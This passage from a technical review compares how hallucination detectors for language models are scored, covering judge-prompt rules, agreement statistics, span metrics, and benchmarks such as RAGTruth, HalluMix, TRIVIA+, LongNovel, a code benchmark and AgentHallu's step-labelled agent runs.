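Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.808.

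The correction for chance agreement matters most when a labeller gives nearly everything the same label. Valjakka and colleagues prompted GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness rule, and it flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers. The annotator found hallucinations in 153 of those 297 and in none of the three that GPT-5.4 passed, so the two agreed on 156 of 300 answers, and p_o = 0.52. Chance alone would give p_e = 0.51 × 0.99 + 0.49 × 0.01 ≈ 0.51, so kappa is only 0.021.

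#### Seven judges under both rules

The researchers also wrote a prompt with the factual rule, telling the judge that "absent from reference" is not the same as "contradicted by reference". With this prompt, GPT-5.4's kappa on the same answers rose to 0.619. The table covers Mistral's 300 answers and counts false alarms and misses against the main annotator's labels.

| Judge | Faithfulness prompt: kappa | False alarms / misses | Factual prompt: kappa | False alarms / misses |
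| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021 | 144 / 0 | 0.619 | 40 / 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.194 | 117 / 2 | 0.626 | 32 / 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.389 | 72 / 19 | 0.601 | 23 / 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 | 28 / 18 | 0.706 | 24 / 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.378 | 60 / 33 | 0.496 | 15 / 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.213 | 89 / 28 | 0.428 | 34 / 52 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.278 | 65 / 43 | 0.218 | 2 / 117 |

GPT-5.4 ranks last of the seven with the faithfulness prompt and third with the factual one. Claude Opus 4.7 changes little, and its kappa on the other two models' answers also rises only slightly, from 0.712 to 0.764 and from 0.740 to 0.764.

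The faithfulness columns don't measure how good the judges are. The faithfulness prompt required the judges to flag any unsupported claim and use no outside knowledge. GPT-5.4 seems to have roughly followed it, while Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have let true but unsupported claims pass. Valjakka and colleagues did not establish why the two differ. They collected no human labels under the faithfulness rule, so GPT-5.4 might well be the better judge for someone who wants that rule.

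Llama-3-8B did worse on Mistral's answers with the factual prompt, missing 117 of the 153 hallucinations. It had passed a check of six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition, so it could follow the rule in easy cases. The factual rule also requires enough knowledge to identify which added details are false, and an 8-billion-parameter model may often lack it.

The factual prompt was longer than the faithfulness prompt and included a decision tree, so its format alone might have improved its results. To test this, the researchers ran GPT-5-mini on all 900 answers with each rule in both a short and a long format. Kappa was 0.409 with the short faithfulness prompt and 0.305 with the long one, compared with 0.714 and 0.739 for the short and long factual prompts. Changing the rule therefore affected kappa much more than changing the format.

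#### The entailment baseline and the deleted additions

Valjakka and colleagues also had an 11-billion-parameter entailment model check each answer against its reference. At the usual threshold of 0.5, kappa was between 0.025 and 0.053, and at least 98% of the errors were false alarms. This was to be expected because entailment models treat true and false additions alike. Lowering the threshold to 0.01, the best value for these answers, raised kappa to between 0.217 and 0.395.

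ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share, erred in the opposite direction. With a threshold chosen on other answers, it raised 12 false alarms on Mistral's answers but missed 81 hallucinations. Several earlier studies of detectors used ROUGE-L thresholds of 0.3 or 0.5 to decide which answers were correct.

A further experiment tested whether the additions caused the false alarms. The researchers took 140 answers that both annotators had labelled sound and had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the part that answered the question, without changing or reordering the remaining words. People checked the results and rejected two. The mean length of the other 138 answers fell from 48.4 words to 15.6. Using the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). So additions caused many of the false alarms, but GPT-5-mini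 flagged 28 answers both before and after the cut.

The findings apply to English questions with short references and to answers from three fairly small models. Apart from the deletion test, every comparison uses one annotator's labels, and the researchers did not record how often the annotator consulted outside sources. The answers were short, and a length limit cut off 258 of the 900. Longer answers may be harder to label. With the factual prompt, the three best judges' labels differed from the annotator's on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

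### How wrong labels change a detector's ranking

Labelling errors matter less if they affect all detectors equally. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, worked out what happens when each label has the same probability p of being wrong, regardless of the answer:

noisy AUROC = true AUROC × (1 - 2p) + p.

If one label in ten is wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have 0.74, and one with 0.70 appears to have 0.66. Every score moves towards 0.5, but the detectors' ranking stays the same.

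The formula holds when hallucinated and sound answers are equally common. If hallucinations are rare, the same rate of labelling errors lowers the measured score more. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated and one label in ten is wrong. Then 90 hallucinated answers keep their label and 90 sound answers are also labelled "hallucinated", so half of the answers with that label are sound. The detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score about 0.65.

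Real labelling errors are rarely random. For instance, a faithfulness labeller mostly mislabels answers with additions, which tend to be long. A detector that gives long answers higher hallucination scores would benefit from those errors even if length had nothing to do with truth. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing the labelling rule that most favours a given method, compared with using an average over several judge models. A score based on the least probable token in an answer ranked among the top three methods on 12.5% of the datasets with the average and on 50% with the most favourable rule. For a score based only on answer length, the share rose from 31.2% to 56.2%.

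*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found the same weakness in published results. Detectors scored well against labels based on word overlap, but much worse against labels from a judge model that the researchers had validated against human judgments. Answer length alone could match some complex detectors. To reduce the influence of any one judge, Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend scoring a detector against each of several judges' labels and averaging the results. Averaging over four judges roughly halved the standard deviation of the estimate.

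A low score can also come from bad labels. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, ran four detectors, including semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, on two models of about 3 billion parameters. AUROC was 0.69 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.46 to 0.59 on TruthfulQA, where a program labelled answers by their word overlap with multiple-choice options. The program rated about 60% of the answers correct, although published accuracy for models of this size is below 30%. The researchers blame the labels, and this gap is good reason to distrust them. But the models may also have repeated TruthfulQA's misconceptions in every sample, and detectors that look for disagreement between samples would miss those errors. Since Mittal and Mittal did not relabel the answers, their results don't show which explanation is right. The TriviaQA scores are uncertain too, because one model gave only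 12 correct answers and the other only 5.

### How much of a span a detector must find

Span scoring adds another choice, because people who agree that a sentence is wrong may mark different words in it. A common measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), which *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025), the paper that introduced PsiloQA, computes on characters:

IoU = characters marked by both / characters marked by either.

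Suppose a person marks "splits off the highest 75%" (26 characters) in the quartile answer from the previous section, and a detector marks only "highest 75%" (11 characters). The IoU is 11/26, or 0.42, and the character-level F1 is 0.59. The score is 0 under a rule that requires identical boundaries and 1 under a rule that requires only the right sentence. Belikova and Rykov give a similar example in which one prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the labels cover characters, words, entities or sentences.

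Belikova and Rykov measured how much annotators differ using Mu-SHROOM, a collection of model answers that several annotators each marked separately. The English test set has 154 answers and 1,665 sets of marks. In 22.3% of the cases where two annotators marked an answer differently, they marked the same number of spans and one annotator's marks lay inside the other's. Belikova and Rykov then treated each annotator as a detector, comparing that person's marks with the characters that most of the others had marked and with those that at least one of the others had marked.

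They also proposed *Span Coverage F1*, a measure for cases where a detector marks only part of the right span. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the detector's spans that lie entirely within a reference span and the share of reference spans that contain at least one of the detector's spans. The score is 1 in the quartile example, but it would be 0 if the person had marked the shorter phrase and the detector the longer one.

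| Measure | One annotator against the majority | One annotator against all marks combined | One character per reference span |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.057 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.031 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

Combining everyone's marks widens the reference spans. That lowers the first three scores but raises Span Coverage F1, because a wider span is more likely to contain the annotator's marks. The last column is a stress test in which an imaginary detector marks a single character in each reference span. It finds only 3.1% of the characters, yet its Span Coverage F1 is perfect. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 alongside character F1 or IoU.

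In the table, a person's character F1 against the majority was 0.653, which gives a sense of what counts as a good score. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), a collection of nine human-labelled test sets, reports a span F1 of 0.642 for GPT-5-mini on Mu-SHROOM. The comparison is rough, because *SHAM-Bench* scores tokens and uses a different reference, but 0.642 may be close to what one annotator would get.

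When Huang and Lane scored whole sentences instead of spans, GPT-5-mini's F1 on Mu-SHROOM rose to 0.944. The choice also changed which detector came first across SHAM-Bench. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth led on spans, with 0.518 to GPT-5-mini's 0.498, but GPT-5-mini led on sentences, with 0.691 to 0.638.

GPT-5-mini found at least part of 74.9% of the spans that people had marked, so many of its apparent errors were disagreements over boundaries. Huang and Lane used GPT-5.4 to sort the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini missed completely, and it classified 64% of them as mistakes by the human labellers. Nobody checked these classifications by hand, and GPT-5.4 might be biased in favour of another OpenAI model.

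A detector can also correctly flag an answer as containing an error without locating the error. In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on answers that models wrote from tool results. One detector built on Llama-3.2-1B had an average F1 of 91.2 out of 100 on whole answers but only 31.2 on spans, while GPT-4o had 65.0 on whole answers and 65.8 on spans. The two detectors' span scores cover different answers, because Ivanov and colleagues scored spans only where the detector had correctly identified the kind of error.

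F1 also depends on how common hallucinations are. If a detector flags everything, it catches every hallucination, and the share of its flags that are correct equals the hallucination rate r, so its F1 is 2r/(1 + r). That is 0.18 when one item in ten is hallucinated and 0.95 when nine in ten are. In SHAM-Bench, a detector trained on PsiloQA had a sentence F1 of 0.906 on one set of summaries and 0.092 on RAGTruth's summaries. In the first set, 91% of the summaries contained a hallucination, and the detector flagged nearly all of them.

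### Before comparing two published scores

The probes of Rathmayr and colleagues had higher AUROCs than semantic entropy in the previous section, but that does not show that the probes are better, because the two were tested differently. Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on answers given from memory and had GPT-4 decide whether each one meant the same as an expected answer. Rathmayr and colleagues used human labels on answers written from supplied material, and had trained their probes on the same collection. A direct comparison would require running both methods on the same answers with the same labels.

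For any two published scores, a reader should check the following:

- Which rule do the labels follow, and did anyone compare a sample of them with human labels made under that rule? Two labellers can agree closely while both apply the wrong one.
- Did models make the errors by themselves, or did researchers plant them? How common are they? Without the hallucination rate, an F1 score is hard to interpret.
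- What unit did the testers score, and how did they convert the detector's output into it? Some tests also give partial credit for "uncertain", which helps a cautious detector.
- Who chose the threshold, and on which data? In the labelling study, ROUGE-L's kappa on Llama's answers was 0.403 with the threshold that worked best on those answers, and 0.353 with thresholds chosen on separate ones.
- Did the detector train on data from the same collection? RAGTruth supplies about 41% of SHAM-Bench. The Llama 2 detector trained on it had a span F1 of 0.835 on RAGTruth's summaries and 0.323 on FaithBench's.

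## Human-labelled answers about prose, long documents, tables and code

Many of the detectors built since 2024 were trained on *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of responses from six language models, all from 2023. The models answered everyday questions using three web passages per question, summarised news articles, and described restaurants and bars from data records. Each record lists attributes such as parking, WiFi and outdoor seating in JSON, a machine-readable format, and comes with up to three customer reviews.

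| Task | Answers | Mean source length (words) | Answers with an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question answering | 5,934 | 243 | 29.1% |
| News summaries | 5,658 | 555 | 29.8% |
| Text from data records | 6,198 | 354 | 68.6% |

Two people labelled each answer independently, agreeing on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans. A third review followed when they differed considerably. They labelled claims that contradicted the source as conflicts and unsupported claims as baseless information. In one evident conflict, the source gives weeks 24 to 30 of pregnancy as the best time for ultrasound pictures, but the model recommended weeks 20 to 32. A claim that a restaurant takes credit cards is baseless when the restaurant's record has nothing about payment, even if the restaurant does take them. RAGTruth therefore follows the faithfulness rule, although a separate tag marks additions that may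 be true. Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in answers to questions.

Some of the errors in the restaurant descriptions depend on how blank fields are read. When a field was blank, models often wrote that the restaurant lacked the feature, and the labellers counted this as baseless. A detector that takes a blank to mean "no" will miss these errors.

### How detectors do on RAGTruth's three tasks

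In 2024 Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to find the errors. Its F1 was 0.456 on answers to questions, 0.476 on summaries and 0.783 on text from records. F1 rises with the hallucination rate, so the higher score on records doesn't mean that it detected errors better there. The published scores imply that about 18% of the question answers in the test set contained errors, against 23% of the summaries and 64% of the texts from records. A program that flagged everything would therefore have an F1 of 0.30, 0.37 and 0.78. GPT-4-turbo scored the same as that program on the records, apparently because it also flagged every text.

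Balanced accuracy removes this effect. The table lists it after F1, calculated from each detector's published scores and those hallucination rates. RAG-HAT (2024) is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The other new entry comes from *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026).

| Detector | Question answering | News summaries | Text from data records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 0.456 / 76% | 0.476 / 68% | 0.783 / 50% |
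| Llama 2 13B, trained on RAGTruth | 0.682 / 83% | 0.591 / 73% | 0.881 / 82% |
| RAG-HAT | 0.748 / 84% | 0.676 / 77% | 0.916 / 89% |
| LettuceDetect, larger version | 0.702 / 83% | 0.597 / 73% | 0.885 / 85% |
| SOPO | 0.727 / 82% | 0.719 / 80% | 0.920 / 89% |

LettuceDetect's F1 is 0.18 higher on records than on questions, but its balanced accuracy is only about 2 percentage points higher. It is still weak on summaries by this measure. By Kovács and Recski's figures, its miss rate is 44% on summaries and 25% on questions, with similar false-alarm rates on both. *SOPO* largely closes that gap.

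SOPO is a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons about an answer and then lists the spans that contain errors. Its training reward was the character-level F1 of that list. When the score was below 0.6, a larger model could provide feedback on the reasoning and a guiding question without revealing the correct spans, and SOPO then tried again. At test time, SOPO runs without the larger model.

Dong and colleagues also scored spans, and summaries were again the hardest task. OpenAI's o3 had a span F1 of 0.485 on summaries, 0.499 on questions and 0.552 on records. In the same order, GPT-5 scored 0.365, 0.444 and 0.457, and SOPO scored 0.557, 0.639 and 0.660. GPT-5 found 71% of the characters that people had marked as wrong, but people had marked only 31% of the characters it marked. GPT-5 and o3, both from 2025, were prompted, while SOPO was trained on RAGTruth's labels.

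One detector in their comparison, Grounded in Context (2025), shows the opposite pattern, with an answer F1 of 0.862 on summaries and 0.722 on records. Its overall figures are plain averages of the three tasks, whereas those for the other detectors pool all the answers. Its makers therefore probably scored it differently, which makes its result weak evidence against the pattern.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends reporting each RAGTruth task separately because pooling them inflates scores. Some researchers test on only part of RAGTruth, so two RAGTruth scores may cover different documents. For example, *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) leaves out the data records because they differ from natural text.

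### Harder summaries and mixed tasks

FaithBench, which Bao and colleagues published in 2025, contains human-labelled summaries on which existing detectors disagreed. This selection excludes the easy cases that every detector gets right, so a low score on FaithBench doesn't show how a detector would do on ordinary summaries. The Llama 2 detector's low score there in Huang and Lane's tests reflects this selection as well as the change of dataset. Huang and Lane also report a span F1 of 0.835 for that detector on RAGTruth's summaries, but Niu and colleagues report only 0.388 for their own Llama 2 detector on the same task, so the two groups probably scored spans differently.

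In *HalluMix*, Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025) compared seven detectors on 6,500 examples, half of them sound and half hallucinated, from fields including news, law, medicine and science. They adapted the examples from existing datasets for entailment, question answering and summarization. People had labelled the entailment pairs, but Emery and colleagues constructed many of the other errors, for instance by pairing a document with a summary of a different one. They cut each source into chunks and shuffled them, then added ten irrelevant chunks to each sound example to imitate poor search results.

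The table shows accuracy for the three detectors with the best overall results. SNLI is a set of entailment pairs, and SQuAD is a set of questions about short passages.

| Detector | Overall | SNLI | SQuAD | Government reports | PubMed summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotient Detections | 0.821 | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.597 | 0.629 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.808 | 0.880 | 0.912 | 0.509 | 0.582 |
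| Patronus Lynx 8B | 0.808 | 0.699 | 0.890 | 0.943 | 0.911 |

Quotient Detections and MiniCheck check each sentence separately and flag the answer if any sentence fails. On summaries they caught almost every hallucinated example but raised many false alarms. Emery and colleagues suggest that a sentence loses its meaning when separated from its neighbours, for example when "it" refers to something two sentences earlier. Flagging the whole answer when one sentence fails adds to the false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of sound sentences, independently of one another, will flag about 40% of sound ten-sentence summaries.

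Lynx reads the source and the answer whole, which may explain why it did so well on summaries. But a summary of the wrong document usually has the wrong topic, so a detector could reject it without checking any facts. Emery and colleagues assumed that every human-written summary was faithful to its document. If some weren't, a few of the apparent false alarms were correct. Only examples without hallucinations contain irrelevant chunks, so any confusion those chunks cause appears as false alarms.

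The detectors' ranking depends on the mix of tasks. Without the summaries, Lynx falls from third to fifth. Emery and colleagues work for Quotient AI, which makes the top-ranked detector. That detector leads the next two by 1.3 percentage points.

HalluMix can't isolate the effect of length. Its summaries average 174 tokens and its answers to questions average 32, but they also differ in subject, style and how the errors arose.

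### Long sources with natural errors

People seldom label answers about long sources because the reading takes so much time. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, reviewed 23 benchmarks against seven properties that they consider desirable:

- natural errors;
- test labels that people have checked;
- long sources;
- training labels with realistic mistakes;
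- both contradicted and unsupported claims;
- answers from several models;
- several subject areas.

None of the 23 had all seven, so Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+. It contains 3,224 answers by three models to questions from five existing datasets. Its sources average 9,300 characters and the longest has 94,000, while the sources for RAGTruth's questions average 1,300. They chose questions on which their largest model's answer shared little wording with the reference answer, to find more errors for the same labelling effort. About 35% of the answers contain a hallucination.

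Between two and six people labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (text such as "based on the article", which makes no claim about the subject). Labelling was difficult even for trained annotators. Individually, they were right about 77% of the time, and their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two labellers, was only 0.46.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 with a plain judging prompt had the highest F1 on TRIVIA+, at 0.694. The same judge scored 0.692 with three worked examples and 0.670 with an automatically improved prompt. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.675 using Claude and 0.614 using a small GPT-4 model, and a Mistral-7B model trained on the collection scored 0.663. On RAGTruth's questions, the trained Mistral model led with 0.671 and the plain judge scored 0.617. Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds for Mistral and SelfCheckGPT that gave the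 best F1 on the test answers, so the plain judge's lead over them on TRIVIA+ is probably understated.

#### How much of the fall comes from length

Every detector had a lower F1 on long sources, but the hallucination rate also fell, from 40.0% for sources under 1,000 characters to 27.8% for those over 5,000. The last column below shows an estimate of how much the lower hallucination rate alone would reduce F1 if each detector's miss and false-alarm rates stayed at their overall values.

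| Detector | F1, short sources | F1, long sources | Fall | Fall expected from the hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, plain prompt | 0.712 | 0.621 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Claude, with examples | 0.711 | 0.594 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Claude, improved prompt | 0.701 | 0.535 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| SelfCheckGPT, Claude | 0.739 | 0.508 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| SelfCheckGPT, small GPT-4 model | 0.700 | 0.506 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
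| Mistral-7B, trained | 0.725 | 0.504 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

The hallucination rate could explain all of the plain judge's fall in score, but less than half of the fall for Mistral and for SelfCheckGPT with Claude. These estimates are rough because the hallucination rates cover all 3,224 answers, while the scores cover only the 645 in the test set.

The remaining difference may not be an effect of length. Chen and colleagues left the longest 16% of examples out of Mistral's training, so the model had little practice with long sources. The hallucination rate also varies by subject. It is 50.0% for questions from DROP, which require counting or comparison within a paragraph, and 14.4% for medical questions about COVID. Chen and colleagues report rates by subject and by length, but not for the two together, so the difference may arise because long sources come with different questions.

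Some detectors can't process the longest sources. ReDeEP, which uses a model's attention weights (numbers for how strongly each token draws on every other), ran out of memory on 14% to 22% of the test answers, even on a processor with 95 gigabytes of memory.

#### Deliberately worse labels

Chen and colleagues also tested how labelling mistakes affect scores. When they replaced the human test labels with a language model's verdicts, the F1 of the judge with worked examples rose from 0.692 to 0.929, even though those verdicts agreed with the human labels only 74.9% of the time. The verdicts came from the same basic prompt as the judge's, so the judge was marked correct when it repeated their mistakes. Randomly flipping 15% of the human labels lowered the plain judge's F1 from 0.694 to 0.609.

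Mistakes in the training labels lowered performance less. Mistral's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, whether the wrong labels came from a language model, dissenting annotators or random flips. Scores hardly changed for the judges that used only a few examples in their prompts.

### Book chapters and whole novels

*Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, NAACL 2025) uses chapters averaging 5,101 tokens and summaries averaging 505. GPT-4o planted the errors by either rewriting one sentence to contradict the original or adding an invented one. The test set has 950 summaries, 52% of them with an error.

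Their detector is built around RoBERTa-large, an encoder that can read only 512 tokens at a time:

1. It cuts the text into chunks of 256 tokens, with room for 32 chunks from the chapter and 8 from the summary.
2. The encoder turns each chunk into a list of numbers.
3. An attention layer takes all the lists together, with a marker between chapter and summary, and learns which chunks matter for the verdict.
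4. A final layer combines the results into one verdict.

This avoids comparing every token with every other, and the model doesn't have to judge each chunk separately. Its reported balanced accuracy is 67.2%, compared with 57.4% for GPT-4o-mini and 54.0% for RefChecker, a claim pipeline that uses GPT-4o-mini. But another table in the paper gives the share of flags that were correct and the share of errors caught, and those figures imply balanced accuracies of about 54%, 52% and 50%. The two sets of numbers can't describe the same verdicts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

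The planted contradictions may also be easier to find than real ones. In one summary of Machiavelli's *The Prince*, GPT-4o changed a line to call mercenaries essential instead of useless. The next sentence still describes them as unreliable, so a reader could notice the problem without checking the book.

#### The same kind of book at four lengths

*LongNovel* (2026) is a cleaner test of length because its sources are all fiction. It uses 29 Chinese novels and English book chapters, joined into passages of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 100,000 tokens. The test set has 200 summaries at each of the two shorter lengths and 100 at each of the others, and half of the summaries contain hallucinations. Some errors occurred naturally and were labelled by a panel of language models, while others were planted. Two people checked 204 of the test summaries against the source. The table shows balanced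 accuracy.

| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0% | 57.5% | 59.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on *LongNovel* | 77.5% | 79.5% | 75.0% | 72.0% |

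Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-v3 lost more than 8 points between the shortest and longest passages, while DeepSeek-v4-flash gained 4.5. A longer source doesn't always make a judge worse, and newer models may handle long sources better. The samples are too small to show much about GPT-5.2, because its 95% confidence interval at 100,000 tokens runs from 65% to 82%, which includes its score at every other length. The target length of the summaries also rises from 900 words to 1,500, so even this test doesn't isolate the effect of source length.

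A judge can score very low because it gives no verdict. Llama-3.1-8B scored zero at the two longest lengths because it repeated itself or wrote a new summary instead, and missing verdicts counted as wrong.

Another method matched short pieces of the summary with windows of the novel, and passed a summary only if every piece passed. With this method, DeepSeek-v3's score fell to 51% at 64,000 tokens and 50% at 100,000. GPT-5.2's scores changed little, at 83% and 75%. When a summary has many pieces, this method needs a judge that rarely raises false alarms.

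### Code, tool output and marked-up documents

Kovács and colleagues built a benchmark in July 2026 from material that coding agents and research assistants read. It covers program code, tool output, scientific papers, README files (introductions to software projects) and Wikipedia pages. The last three are in markdown, a text format that marks headings, lists and tables. The errors in all five sources are planted. For comparison, the test set also includes RAGTruth and PsiloQA, which contain errors that models made naturally.

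The code examples start from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems and the fixes that programmers wrote for them. Each fix serves as a correct answer, presented as a whole function, a fragment or an editing instruction. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, proposes a small replacement, such as a wrong condition, a behaviour nobody requested or a function that doesn't exist. A program makes the replacement and records its exact position. It rejects proposals that change too much of the answer or whose supposedly invented name already appears in the evidence. Only about half of the proposals for code passed these checks. The other four sources went through a similar process, except that a different model wrote the correct answers and then proposed the replacements.

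Kovács and colleagues reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged possible problems, those cases were judged again in a second round without reference to the first verdicts, and the researchers settled the remaining disputes by looking at the original code. They removed 23 examples, tightened 235 span boundaries and relabelled five examples as sound. The test labels for tool output and markdown were only checked automatically.

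Their best detector is LettuceDetect's successor, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model trained on examples from all seven sources. The table compares its span F1 with that of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model prompted to do the same task.

| Source | Test examples | Origin of errors | Trained 2B detector | gpt-oss-120b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 2,015 | planted | 0.602 | 0.177 |
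| Tool output | 617 | planted | 0.719 | 0.331 |
| Scientific papers | 440 | planted | 0.749 | 0.602 |
| README files | 641 | planted | 0.866 | 0.666 |
| Wikipedia pages | 1,388 | planted | 0.817 | 0.658 |
| PsiloQA | 2,897 | natural | 0.732 | not tested |
| RAGTruth | 2,700 | natural | 0.574 | not tested |
| All | 10,698 | both | 0.689 | not tested |

The overall score of 0.689 depends on how many examples come from each source. PsiloQA and RAGTruth supply more than half of the examples, and an unweighted average of the scores for the seven sources would be 0.723.

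The detector scores lower on code than it does overall because the errors are short and can look valid. An average code answer has about 1,800 characters, and a hallucinated one has just under two wrong spans, each of which may be a single name. Some of the wrong names exist elsewhere in the program. If a user asks for a change to one field and the answer changes another, the code can look valid, and the mistake can be found only by comparing it with the request. The detector is better at recognising that an answer contains an error than at locating the error. Its F1 for whole code answers is 0.835, compared with 0.67 for flagging every answer.

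Judges without special training often marked correct new lines of code as fabricated, because a fix contains lines that aren't in the existing program. With instructions written for code, Nemotron-3-Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, found 59% of the wrong characters, but only 13% of the characters it marked were wrong. MiniCheck-7B caught every hallucinated answer, but only half of the answers it flagged were hallucinated, so it must have flagged nearly everything.

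The gap between the small trained detector and the large judges probably overstates the value of training. The detector learned from errors planted by the same procedure, and may have picked up patterns specific to it. It also learned how long the marked spans should be, which the judges had to guess.

These results give little information about tables. The papers, README files and Wikipedia pages include some tables, but Kovács and colleagues do not score these separately. RAGTruth's restaurant records are also structured data, but they consist of a few named fields, so reading them doesn't require matching rows with columns.

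### Which differences recur across datasets

Summaries are difficult in more than one collection. The probes that Rathmayr and colleagues trained on RAGTruth did worst on summaries in both RAGTruth and HaluEval, although they work differently from Dong and colleagues' detectors. On HalluMix, the sentence-by-sentence detectors also did badly on long summaries. But LettuceDetect missed many hallucinations, while the HalluMix detectors raised false alarms, so a single remedy is unlikely to fix both problems.

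Checking a long answer in pieces also failed on HalluMix's summaries, on book chapters with RefChecker, and on novels with DeepSeek-v3. GPT-5.2 was the exception. The evidence on the effect of source length is mixed. The plain Claude judge's drop in performance on TRIVIA+ may be due entirely to the hallucination rate, and DeepSeek-v4-flash did better on longer novels.

The high F1 on text generated from data records comes from one benchmark, RAGTruth, and is mostly due to its high hallucination rate. The low score on code also comes from a single benchmark. Every error in that benchmark's code was planted, so the score doesn't measure how often detectors would miss the mistakes coding agents make on their own.

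The origin of the errors may matter more than the type of document. The trained detector of Kovács and colleagues had a span F1 of 0.866 on README files and 0.574 on RAGTruth, a wider gap than between README files and code. Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast within question answering, where their trained Mistral model had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, in which a model wrote the errors on request, and 0.671 on RAGTruth's questions. Part of that difference comes from the hallucination rate, which is 50% in HaluEval and about 18% in RAGTruth's questions. But Mistral's accuracy also fell, from 99.6% to 87.4%, even though accepting every answer would be right about 82% of the time on RAGTruth and only 50% on HaluEval.

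## Agent runs labelled step by step

To test detectors on mistakes that agents make on their own, people have to read whole transcripts and decide where each run went wrong. Annotators for *TRAIL* (2025), an early collection of runs labelled this way, needed 30 to 40 minutes per run, so most of these collections contain about a thousand runs or fewer.

AgentHallu (Liu, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) contains 693 runs from seven agent frameworks, which are software that lets a model plan, call tools and read the results. GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o powered about two thirds of the agents. The tasks cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, everyday assistance and tool use. Runs average 7.6 steps, and the longest has 43. The agent hallucinated in 443 runs, which annotators sorted into five categories.

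| Category | What goes wrong | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | the plan assumes invented facts or sets subgoals that don't fit the task | 67 |
| Retrieval | a bad search query, wrong material, or a summary that distorts it | 82 |
| Reasoning | a false inference or calculation | 118 |
| Human interaction | the agent passes on a user's incorrect message | 73 |
| Tool use | a missing, unnecessary or conflicting call, or wrong values in a call | 103 |

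### The earliest correction that repairs the answer

A run counts as hallucinated in AgentHallu if its final answer is wrong. Let y be the run's answer and y* the correct one. Let y(t) be the answer the agent would reach if someone replaced step t with a correct version and the agent continued from there. Then

H = {t : y ≠ y* and y(t) = y*}, and the root step is the smallest t in H.

Suppose an agent has to work out how many more people live in one city than in another. In step 2 it copies a population from the wrong year, and in step 3 it subtracts. Either correcting step 2 or using the right figure in step 3 would fix the answer. Step 2 is the root step because it comes first.

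The definition can leave H empty for a failed run that contains two independent errors. For example, an agent might copy a wrong number in step 2 and also subtract wrongly in step 3. Correcting step 2 won't help if the agent still subtracts wrongly, and correcting only step 3 leaves the wrong number in place. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by assuming that everything after the corrected step goes right, which makes step 2 the root.

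Liu, Yang and colleagues' labelling procedure relies on people's judgment of what a correction would have done. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro each drafted a solution from the question and the correct answer, and language models used these drafts to suggest a root step. Ten annotators with graduate-level training then checked the suggestions and traced errors back to their origin. Before discussing their disagreements, the annotators agreed on the root step in 77.9% of cases and on whether the run was hallucinated in 98.9%. The second figure is high because that decision only required comparing two answers.

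### Whole runs and single steps

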